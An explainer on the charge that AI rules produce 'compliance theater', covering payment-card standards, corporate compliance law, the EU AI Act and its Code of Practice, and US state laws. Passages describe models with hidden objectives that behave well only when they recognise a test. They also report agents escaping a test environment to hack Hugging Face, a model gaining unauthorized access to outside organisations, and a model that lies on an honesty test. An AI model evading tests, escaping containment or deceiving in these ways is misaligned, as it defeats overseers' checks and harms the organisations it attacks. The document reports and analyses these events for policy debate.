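# Compliance theater: the charge that AI rules produce paperwork instead of safety

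## What the charge means and where the phrase came from

Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a rule, or appears to, without reducing the harm the rule targets. It is also called checkbox, tick-box or performative compliance. In debates about artificial intelligence, critics apply the phrase to laws, voluntary codes and company policies that they say lead developers to produce documents, audits or certificates without making their systems any safer. Some of these critics want fewer rules, and others want stricter ones.

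The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. Before selling it, a company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. For most high-risk systems the company does this itself, with outside control only in very limited cases, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*. Suppose a company documents its risk management, data checks and arrangements for human supervision, signs the declaration and starts selling. The software may still turn away qualified women more often than equally qualified men. A critic who calls this compliance theater means that the company has completed its paperwork but the applicants are no better off.

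The charge combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that producing a document is enough to comply with the rule, which anyone can check by reading the rule and looking at how it is enforced. The second is that the document does not reflect how safe the system is. Testing this requires comparing the document with some measurement of the system or of the harm. The third is that the document reassures the public or shields the firm from liability, and the evidence for this is in court rulings, fines and what buyers believe. A rule can fit one claim and not the others. For example, it may produce useless safety reports that deceive no one, because nobody trusts them and no court credits them.

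People often call other failings compliance theater too. One is non-compliance, where firms do not do what the rule requires. In July 2006, a writer on the security blog Shostack + Friends (2006) cited the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose on businesses that handle card data, as a model of ineffective regulation. Compliance had just risen from 10% to about 20%. A standard that four firms in five do not meet may need better enforcement, but its failures are little evidence of what happens when firms obey it. Cost is a separate complaint. In her opening statement at *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2009), a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing she chaired, Representative Yvette Clarke put the cost of the same standard at up to $18 million a year for the largest merchants. If that money prevents theft,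 the standard may cost more than it is worth without being theater.

### Security theater and the payment-card dispute

Nobody has established who coined the phrase "compliance theater" or who first applied it to AI. The idea is easier to trace, through writing on security and on corporate governance.

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, introduced the term "security theater" in 2003 for measures that give the feeling of security without the reality. In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) gave the examples of guards who check photo IDs in office lobbies and the National Guard troops who stood in US airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Frightened people want their leaders to do something. The measures Schneier thinks work best, such as investigation, intelligence and emergency response, are mostly invisible, so politicians choose ones people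 can see.

Schneier had already conceded that theater has a use. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, reported a conference talk on the psychology of security. People who feel less safe than they are can make bad choices, such as avoiding planes when the alternatives are more dangerous, and a reassuring show can bring their feelings closer to the facts. An audience member objected that if the danger later grows, people will keep the good feeling and underestimate it. In the 2009 essay Schneier still held that people's feelings of security matter, but wanted leaders to address them directly, without theater. The concession is hard to apply to a technology whose dangers are in dispute, because reassurance helps only where fear exceeds the danger, and judging that requires knowing how large the danger is.

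Airport theater is aimed at the traveling public, but a regulated firm also has to satisfy an assessor, and that version of the problem became acute with payment cards. PCI DSS is a private standard that the card companies enforce with fines or by refusing a merchant their services. Small businesses certify themselves each year, while larger merchants need validation from a qualified assessor. Hannaford Brothers, an American grocery chain, was certified while hackers had malicious code on servers at every one of its stores. The code copied card data as customers paid, and the breach exposed an estimated 4.2 million card records, according to The Register's *Regulatory compliance 'irrelevant' to security*. Documents that the House Committee on Homeland Security obtained show that Hannaford received its certification on February 28, 2008, one day after it learned that criminals were using card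 numbers stolen from its network.

Bennie Thompson, the committee's chairman, concluded that the standard "allows companies to check boxes, but not necessarily be secure". Gordon Rapkin, chief executive of the security vendor Protegrity, told The Register that some firms shopped for assessors who would pass them, and that some assessors used the visit to sell remedies. Rapkin, whose own company sold security tools, also thought the standard had improved security and probably reduced fraud. Critics made the same complaint about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US financial-reporting law of 2002. *Catching up, and some retrospective thoughts* (Epstein, 2007) describes a customer who demanded a strong encryption method because auditors said the law required it, but who left default passwords unchanged.

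The mandates had defenders too. Dark Reading's *How SOX and PCI have actually improved enterprise security, vendors notwithstanding* (2007) credited regulation with pulling companies away from whatever products vendors were pushing. Lane (2009), in *Compliance vs. Security*, asked why firms that did the bare minimum under a mandate would spend more on security without one. Lane gave the example of the many companies that bought web application firewalls, which filter traffic to a website, to comply with PCI DSS and then set them only to monitor. The purchase met the requirement and did little for security, but on Lane's reading of corporate motives the same firms would otherwise have bought nothing. Retailers wanted a different rule. Their spokesman David Hogan told Congress that card companies should stop requiring merchants to store card data, as Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards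 'Elaborate Patch'* reported.

The Hannaford case shows that a merchant can be breached while certified. Showing that certified merchants were no safer than others would require comparing breach rates for similar merchants with and without certification.

In *Compliance Cautions*, a paper for the 2020 Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues assumed that an organization follows a standard to the letter and does nothing else, then looked for what could still go wrong. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years of security experience, audited three US standards line by line, with at least three researchers on each standard. They logged problems independently, discarded those they could not agree on, and sorted the remaining 148 by root cause.

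| Standard | Under-defined process | Data vulnerability | Ambiguous specification | Unenforceable control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 (federal tax data) | 27 | 37 | 14 | 3 | 81 |
| PCI DSS (payment cards) | 29 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 46 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 (electric grid) | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| All three | 76 | 45 | 24 | 3 | 148 |

An under-defined process lacks instructions needed for a secure implementation. The grid standard, for instance, requires operators to install software patches but not to try them on a test system first. A data vulnerability is worse because following the text creates the conditions for a breach. The tax standard lets technicians restore a backup after an attack without checking whether the attacker infected it too. Ambiguous specifications leave room for an unsafe reading. For example, the tax standard calls for a review after any "significant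 change" but doesn't define the term. Two sections of PCI DSS add audit checks only for firms that use certain controls, so a firm can avoid failing a check by not having the control. The researchers rated this a low risk.

Four practitioners reviewed 49 of the problems, a sample weighted toward the most serious. They confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. But the reviewer for the grid standard, who had helped write many of the standards in that family, confirmed only one problem out of nine and called seven plausible. All four reviewers had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, as the researchers had assumed.

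Even perfect compliance therefore leaves known security gaps, and a firm's security depends on what else it does. New York City's cyber defense office resolved one objection to the tax standard by encrypting whole tax records, which the standard did not require. Stevens and colleagues did not count breaches or compare compliant organizations with others, so the standards may still prevent a good deal of harm. Some of the defects were also easy to fix. The drafters of the next version of PCI DSS extended its protections from the part of a network that holds card data to the whole network, as the researchers had recommended. The tax agency, however, sent only automated replies to the researchers' nine attempts to contact it.

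### Cosmetic compliance in corporate law

Legal scholars who studied how courts punish companies raised a similar worry. Since 1991, US federal sentencing guidelines have offered a lower fine to a convicted company that had an effective program for preventing and detecting violations. Laufer (1999), in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, compared such programs to insurance. A company buys just enough compliance to shift the blame for an offense to the employee who committed it, and any further spending looks inefficient. Once protected, the company has less reason to take care, an effect economists call moral hazard. If senior managers also knowingly ignore lawbreaking, buying compliance can lead to more misconduct.

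Laufer argued that this paradox holds only under certain conditions, and that it would not apply to a program that changed incentives inside the firm. Much of the evidence came from surveys, including one in which 27% of respondents at large and medium-sized firms said their organization knowingly broke the law at least sometimes. These answers suggest that many programs were weak, but they cannot show that the programs made conduct worse.

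One of Laufer's headings was "Cosmetic Compliance". Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, built a general argument under that name in 2003:

1. US law reduces or removes a firm's liability if the firm has an "effective" internal compliance structure. Under the sentencing guidelines, such a structure can cut a fine by up to 60%.
2. Courts and regulators, looking back after an offense, cannot easily tell whether a program worked.
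3. They therefore reward the parts they can see, such as a code of conduct, staff training or a complaints procedure. Some lower courts accepted an anti-harassment policy and a complaints procedure as sufficient proof that an employer had taken reasonable care.
4. Firms build the visible parts. A firm that profits from misconduct can copy them and carry on, while an honest firm must add them too, for fear of a harsher penalty when some employee breaks the law.
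5. The public ends up with too little deterrence and a great deal of spending on programs that may not work.

Krawiec argues that lawyers and consultants contribute to the process because vague law lets them define what counts as an adequate program, and they earn money from supplying one.

The argument's account of what courts reward is stronger for employment law than for criminal sentencing. Krawiec reports that between 1994 and 2001 only two organizations received a lighter sentence for having an effective program. Firms still seem to have responded to the promise of lighter sentences. In a survey of ethics officers, 53% said that the guidelines had strongly influenced their organization's commitment to ethics. Krawiec found only three large studies that systematically tested whether the recommended program structures work, and none found a deterrent effect. In one of them, Marie McKendall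 and colleagues found that companies with more of these structures had more willful and repeat violations of workplace-safety law. But companies already in trouble may be the most likely to adopt programs, so the correlation does not show that the programs did harm.

Garrett and Mitchell (2020), in *Testing Compliance*, offer a reason why better evidence has been slow to arrive. A company that tests its compliance program creates a record that prosecutors and plaintiffs can use against it, so it may sensibly prefer not to know whether the program works. Almost all of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, publicized extensive compliance programs, but few disclosed any systematic attempt to measure their effects. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a cosmetic program from a working one, so they cannot assume that a given program is cosmetic.

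Sociologists and accounting scholars have made much the same argument. From the early 1990s, the American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied what she called symbolic structures, the policies, offices and grievance procedures that employers created in response to vague civil-rights law. Judges came to treat the presence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often inspect an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself, which pushes organizations to make themselves auditable. In his account, this can happen even when managers and auditors are honest.

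### Audit-washing and the AI rules at issue

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied these concerns to AI in 2022, in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Audit-washing, a term modeled on greenwashing, means using a weak or ill-defined audit to make a harmful or unlawful practice look approved. One of their examples is a privacy assessment of Google. US regulators often make companies obtain such assessments when settling privacy cases, but the assessors measure a firm against its own goals, not an outside standard. Google's assessment suggested perfect compliance for a period when courts ruled against the company several times, in some cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

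Their longest example fits the label less well. In 2020 outside auditors published an 89-page civil rights audit that Facebook had commissioned, and their findings were severe. Facebook did not have to act on them, and its chief operating officer said the company would not make every change the auditors proposed. The audit reassured hardly anyone. It failed because its recommendations were not enforced, and better auditing alone would not have changed that. Goodman and Trehu want audits to continue, with settled answers to four questions: who conducts the audit, what it covers, why, and by what standard.

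Critics now direct the charge at four kinds of AI rule. Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to show, before sale, that the system meets the law's requirements. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers of general-purpose AI models a way to show that they comply with the Act. A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, some US states have passed laws that mirror this practice. Mandatory audits include the yearly bias audit under New York City's Local Law 144, in which an independent auditor compares how a hiring tool treats applicants of different sexes and races.

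## The critics' case: AI rules can be met on paper

Critics who call AI rules theater have the most to point to in conformity assessment, because the AI Act spells out every step between a finished system and a signed declaration. Nobody has to take those steps yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Makers of hiring tools originally had to comply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The critics are therefore arguing from the text of the law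 and from how companies have prepared for it.

### From classification to declaration

A company that builds software to rank job applicants first decides whether its system counts as high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a provider can exempt a listed system that it judges to pose no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human. The provider must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasons, but nobody has to approve them before the sale, and the Omnibus shortened the database entry. A ranking tool should not qualify for the exemption, since the Act counts any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk. Even so, a provider that described its ranker as a tool for sorting files could sell it as exempt until an authority questioned it. The Commission's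 guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

A company that accepts the high-risk label then has to work out what the law requires. The Act calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, data checked for bias and effective human oversight, but it sets no figures. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, draft them at the European Commission's request, in a committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise.

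The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The first to reach the Official Journal, EN 18286, took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organizes its responsibilities, development work and records. CEN-CENELEC promised companies "a clearer route to demonstrate conformity" in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A standard like this applies to the company more than to the product. It can require a procedure for testing the ranking tool without setting a limit on the gap between men and women, so a firm could follow it faithfully and still sell a biased tool. Michael Power's complaint about audits of control systems applies here too.

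The drafters are also in a hurry. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided, as an exceptional measure, to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the earlier enquiry among national members and stakeholders went well. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A flaw that a reviewer has already spotted can therefore remain in the standard companies rely on, unless the Commission catches it in its review before listing the standard. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed for more openness about how the standards are made.

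The company also writes the technical file, which describes the system, the data behind it and the tests the company ran. The tool might shortlist 60 of 100 men who apply for jobs and 45 of 100 equally qualified women. In testing, the company might find that the tool agreed with human recruiters 90% of the time for both sexes. If the recruiters had favored men, the tool could match them closely and repeat their bias. The Act requires the file to include measures of possible discrimination. But equal accuracy for men and women is a common measure of fairness, so the company could truthfully report the 90% figures and leave out the gap in shortlisting.

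For a hiring tool, the company also judges whether the file shows compliance. This procedure is called internal control, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the legal text. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical file and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the different procedures for other systems.

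| Type of system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, policing and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider alone | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
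| AI in products under existing EU safety law | Usually an outside body, though some product laws let manufacturers that apply harmonised standards assess themselves | August 2, 2028 |

The Omnibus amended parts of Article 43, but its recitals confirm that within Annex III only biometric systems currently involve outside bodies. Outside review of even these systems may become rarer as more standards appear, since a provider that applies the standards in full can choose internal control. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, an outside body examines the same two things as internal control does, the quality management system and the technical file. It can also demand further tests or run its own, so its review can go well beyond reading documents. But the provider usually picks the body, and payment-card merchants with the same freedom reportedly shopped for lenient assessors.

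The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm. Nobody will have evidence of this until companies have used the procedure for some time.

Finally, the company signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on its product and starts selling. Signing makes the company legally responsible for compliance, but no authority countersigns. A provider that lawfully sold the first unit of a model before the deadline can skip all of these steps and keep selling that model until it significantly changes the design. From classification to sale, the law never requires anyone outside the company to look at how a hiring tool treats applicants, so the company can bring the tool to market with only documents it writes and checks itself.

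### The Act's checks after sale

The Act relies on later checks to catch what self-assessment misses. Providers must monitor how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products already on sale, can demand the technical file, investigate and order a system off the market. When one company makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office usually has that job. The European Parliament and Council gave it powers to inspect premises and impose fines and periodic penalties.

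Under the 2024 text of the Act, a provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Authorities can also fine a provider that misclassifies a system to escape the rules. Under Article 82, they can demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights, so a provider cannot always satisfy them by showing that its paperwork is in order.

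These powers depend on someone noticing a problem. A rejected applicant rarely learns how the software ranked everyone else, so a biased hiring tool gives fewer warning signs than a machine that injures its operator. The authorities also need staff, and delays in setting up the authorities were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The Omnibus dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2, 2027, so each provider will have more say over what it watches for.

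### Fewer rules or stricter ones

Critics who point to these weaknesses want opposite remedies, and not all of them use the word "theater". Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) recorded both sides in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants, choosing companies and civil society groups with different backgrounds. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, gave the researchers access to its networks. This sample shows which arguments people make but not how common each one is.

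Companies complained mostly about cost and duplication. An industrial engineering firm said that compliance required staff and consultants "that actually add no real value". Jungheinrich, a German forklift maker, wanted to register its systems instead of writing and updating "those 20 or 50 required documents". The online bank N26 estimated the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules at about 90%.

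Duplication, like the cost of PCI DSS, is a separate complaint from theater, because N26's customers keep whatever protection its existing controls give them. The complaint also has little bearing on hiring software, whose makers have no equivalent of a banking supervisor.

One interviewee, Maria Zerhusen, did come from that business, as head of research at Empion, a German company that builds AI for human resources. Zerhusen called the Act's requirements "by no means unfeasible" and described documentation as part of good engineering, but thought compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. Zerhusen also thought firms that took the law seriously were losing out to firms that ignored it because no authority was enforcing it yet. That complaint is about non-compliance, and stronger enforcement would address it.

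The interviews contain signs of compliance for show. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, a German medical software firm, described tenders in which suppliers must promise that a product meets, now and in the future, "all legal requirements that may apply". A promise that broad gives the buyer almost no information. The engineering firm's representative described the temptation to meet some basic requirements and hope for mild penalties, and called it the wrong approach. Krawiec's account of cosmetic compliance predicts this behavior. But the interviewees were talking about duties that had not started, so their remarks cannot show what firms will do once authorities enforce those duties.

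SAP, the German software company, wanted lawmakers to leave more to manufacturers and "trust the manufacturers that they know what they do". Others asked for a single document to replace several, or for recognition of certificates they already held. Few wanted to abolish the Act. Hacker and colleagues report broad support for its aims and reject deregulation themselves. They would move hiring tools from the high-risk list to a separate directive on AI at work, drawn up in consultation with employers and unions, because the risks there are serious and specific.

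Civil society participants thought the Act gave companies too much leeway. One said that the unclear boundary of the high-risk category sounded like "a loophole to opt out". Some users of high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but a participant said the questionnaire the Commission was planning for this was minimal and "that makes it useless". Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, doubted that the Act's transparency rules would help much, because the public would see little of the information. Bering also expected staff shortages to produce "a de facto enforcement moratorium" even if the EU kept its original dates.

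The Australian technology-policy consultant Roger Clarke is harsher still in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act against a Normative Framework* (2026). He scored the Act's separate regimes for different kinds of AI against 16 criteria for effective regulation and judged that every regime falls short. He argues that lawmakers acted "to placate widespread public concern" but wrote so many ambiguities and exceptions into the Act that it will probably fail to control the harm. He also argues that its definition of an AI system is loose enough to cover a program that did a bakery's valuations in 1951, and that companies face "a blizzard of words".

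Clarke acknowledges that the scores are subjective, and they rate the law's design before its high-risk rules applied. A definition that covers too much software is also an unexpected flaw in a law that critics call weak. This flaw supports the charge of compliance theater only indirectly, because firms that cannot tell what a law requires may produce documents as a precaution.

Vague rules bother both companies and civil society groups. Companies have to pay lawyers to interpret the text, and civil society groups fear that companies will interpret it in their own favor. Clear and demanding standards would partly satisfy both, but the two sides would still disagree about who should check a hiring tool. Some companies want to be trusted more, while civil society groups want published assessments and well-staffed authorities. Companies have gained more so far. The Omnibus gave them later dates,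 a shorter registration form and simpler quality management for small and medium-sized firms, and it left internal control in place.

### What tests cannot establish

A strict outside assessor would also find that a law can require evidence that present tests cannot supply. With a hiring tool, the difficulty is mostly practical. Anyone with the data can count how many men and women the tool shortlists, but detecting small gaps takes large samples. A tester needs roughly 1,600 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shortlisting rates of 50% and 45%, at the usual 5% significance level. Splitting the applicants by ethnicity as well takes many more, and the company may not have ethnicity data. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, told Hacker and colleagues that data protection law and the Act's bias checks together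 created a "compliance dilemma". The Omnibus has since let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to look for bias ahead of their deadline, subject to safeguards.

Many companies also build on a model someone else trained. A small legal-technology firm in the same study said of open-source models that it had "no real insight into how they were trained". Such a firm can document what it asked and tested, but it cannot vouch for how the model was trained.

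The problem is most serious for properties that a system could conceal, such as a hidden objective, a goal that the system picked up in training and pursues only in some circumstances. The Act does not use this term, but it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and its recitals include problems of human control among those risks. To rule out such problems, a provider would need evidence that its model has no hidden objective.

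Behavioral tests record what a system does with the inputs that testers try. A system with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of passing *n* independent tests that resemble real use. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After a thousand tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a model that handles a million requests a day.

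A hidden objective undermines even that estimate, because the tests no longer resemble real use. Suppose a model misbehaves only when nothing in its input suggests that it is being tested. It will pass every test it can recognize, however many testers run, so the results cannot distinguish it from a model with no hidden objective. Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations, which may reveal problems that its behavior does not, but they cannot yet certify that no problems remain.

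A sincere firm in this position also produces paperwork. It runs the available tests, follows a written process and has senior staff sign the result. An assessor with no better test can only confirm that the process took place. If the regulator asks for more, the firm can add pages about the process, but it still knows no more about the model's objectives. Krawiec worried about firms that fake compliance, but here an honest firm produces similar documents because nobody knows how to obtain the evidence the law requires.

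The documents are still useful, because tests catch the failures they cover. No test proves that a bridge or a drug will never fail, and safety law generally requires acceptable risk, as the AI Act does. A company that reports 1,000 clean tests and explains what they cannot rule out gives a regulator accurate information. The file becomes theater if the company presents the same result as proof that the model has no hidden objectives. The maker of a hiring tool has less excuse, because it can count whom the software shortlists. If the maker leaves that count out of its file, the cause is a rule that lets the company choose its own measure and check its own work.

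## The defenders' case: written duties give regulators something to enforce

Defenders of these rules mostly accept that a document does not make an AI system safe, but they value it because others can act on it. Suppose a company commits in writing to rate every new model, before release, for the risk that it escapes human control. Anyone can then check whether a new model came with a rating. If it did not, or if the company's own tests contradict the rating, a regulator can punish the company for a broken promise or a false statement without proving that the model was dangerous. Outside researchers who read the rating may find mistakes that the company missed or did not want to find. After a few years of reading such documents, lawmakers should know which tests are worth requiring of every company.

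The argument works only if companies make specific promises and someone enforces them. Both conditions are easiest to examine in the rules for the most capable models, where companies wrote the promises first and governments added penalties later.

### How company promises became law

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House, among other things, to test their models before release. Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December. Each tied safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers committed to keeping such frameworks, and CSIS counts 20 signatories.

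Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, defends voluntary commitments as a normal way for safety law to begin. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations, and those practices later formed the basis of federal rules. A voluntary practice can also gain legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often looks at what similar companies do, so it can hold a firm to a common safeguard that the firm never promised to adopt.

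California made AI developers' safety promises binding with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, though CSIS found no whistleblower protection in it.

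Neither law requires companies to hire an outside evaluator. According to CSIS, earlier versions of both bills did, but legislators removed that duty and required developers only to disclose whether they used one. Illinois has since approved a law, SB 315, that requires outside evaluation.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. A signatory writes a safety framework and then works through the same steps for each model:

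1. It identifies the severe risks the model could pose. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests the model, usually with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be.
3. It compares the result with risk tiers that it defined in advance. If the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
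4. It sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning before the model goes on sale.
5. It keeps monitoring the model, protects it from theft and reports serious incidents, within two days in the most urgent cases.

A provider that declines to sign the EU's AI code of practice must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. Caroli and Uuk (2025), in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, expected the AI Office to treat signatories as acting in good faith and give them time to implement the Code. A company that refused would have to justify its own methods to regulators who trusted it less. Under the Act, the Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not bring the presumption of compliance that comes with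 following a harmonised standard.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act, and that this over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". Meta's complaint about the burden is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Code requires nothing of substance, although a company can resent expensive paperwork too.

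Caroli and Uuk thought the burden was modest. Many leading developers already had safety frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum, their industry group, had acknowledged that the Code largely matched best practice. If so, the Code may change little of what these companies do. But it does make them answerable to a regulator if they stop. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting. Caroli and Uuk also criticized the drafters, who they said had already weakened the text substantially and had held workshops that only model providers could attend.

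Chatham House saw the Code's main achievements as clarifying the Act's duties and giving other governments a process to learn from. It also noted that many companies protested and then signed. Their signatures show that they preferred the Code to the alternatives, but are little evidence of whether their models became safer.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

For the Code's first year, the AI Office had no power to punish anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations of a model under Article 92 and require corrective measures under Article 93. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines have the same ceiling as for high-risk systems. A company can be fined for giving a misleading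 answer. The Office can also go beyond checking documents by testing the model and comparing its own results with the provider's.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

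Two incidents that summer gave the Office something more specific to ask about. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

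Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Defenders want written duties to work this way, with a regulator able to compel a better account when it finds a company's first one thin.

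All the enforcement steps reported up to late November were requests for information. The Office has not announced a model evaluation, a corrective order or a fine, although it has invited experts to a workshop on evaluating the most capable models. It may also lack authority over the events that prompted its questions. Some lawyers mentioned in Constantin's article think the Act's research exemption leaves the Office no authority over testing. If they are right, the Office can police the documents for a model on sale but not the experiments in which agents escaped.

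### Companies accused of breaking their own frameworks

In the United States, outsiders have done most of the comparing of AI companies' conduct with their written commitments. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires, which committed it to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

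OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. California has announced no penalty under SB 53.

The accusation supports the defenders on one point, since a small nonprofit found the missing tiers by reading public documents, without needing access to the models. Still, OpenAI could fill the gap by publishing four numbers for each model. Whether that made anyone safer would depend on the tests behind the numbers and the safeguards each tier triggered.

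Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out the Midas Project's earlier accusations and the replies.

| Company and model | Commitment | Alleged breach | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 (2025) | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test | The model scored 71.9%, and xAI released it a week after publishing the limit | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |
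| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | To add safeguards against misaligned behavior once a model reaches "High" cyber capability | The safeguards fell short of the framework's standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the duty applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods |
| Google, updated Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) | To evaluate a model again after a material gain in performance | Google published no new risk evaluation, though a reasoning score had more than doubled | The existing evaluations applied, and Google had run further safety tests |

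All three companies defended themselves by interpreting their own rules, and no independent body existed to settle the disputes before release. SB 53 now lets California's attorney general take such a case to court, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites.

California's largest case so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its internal policies. The attack involved hundreds of agents and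 lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

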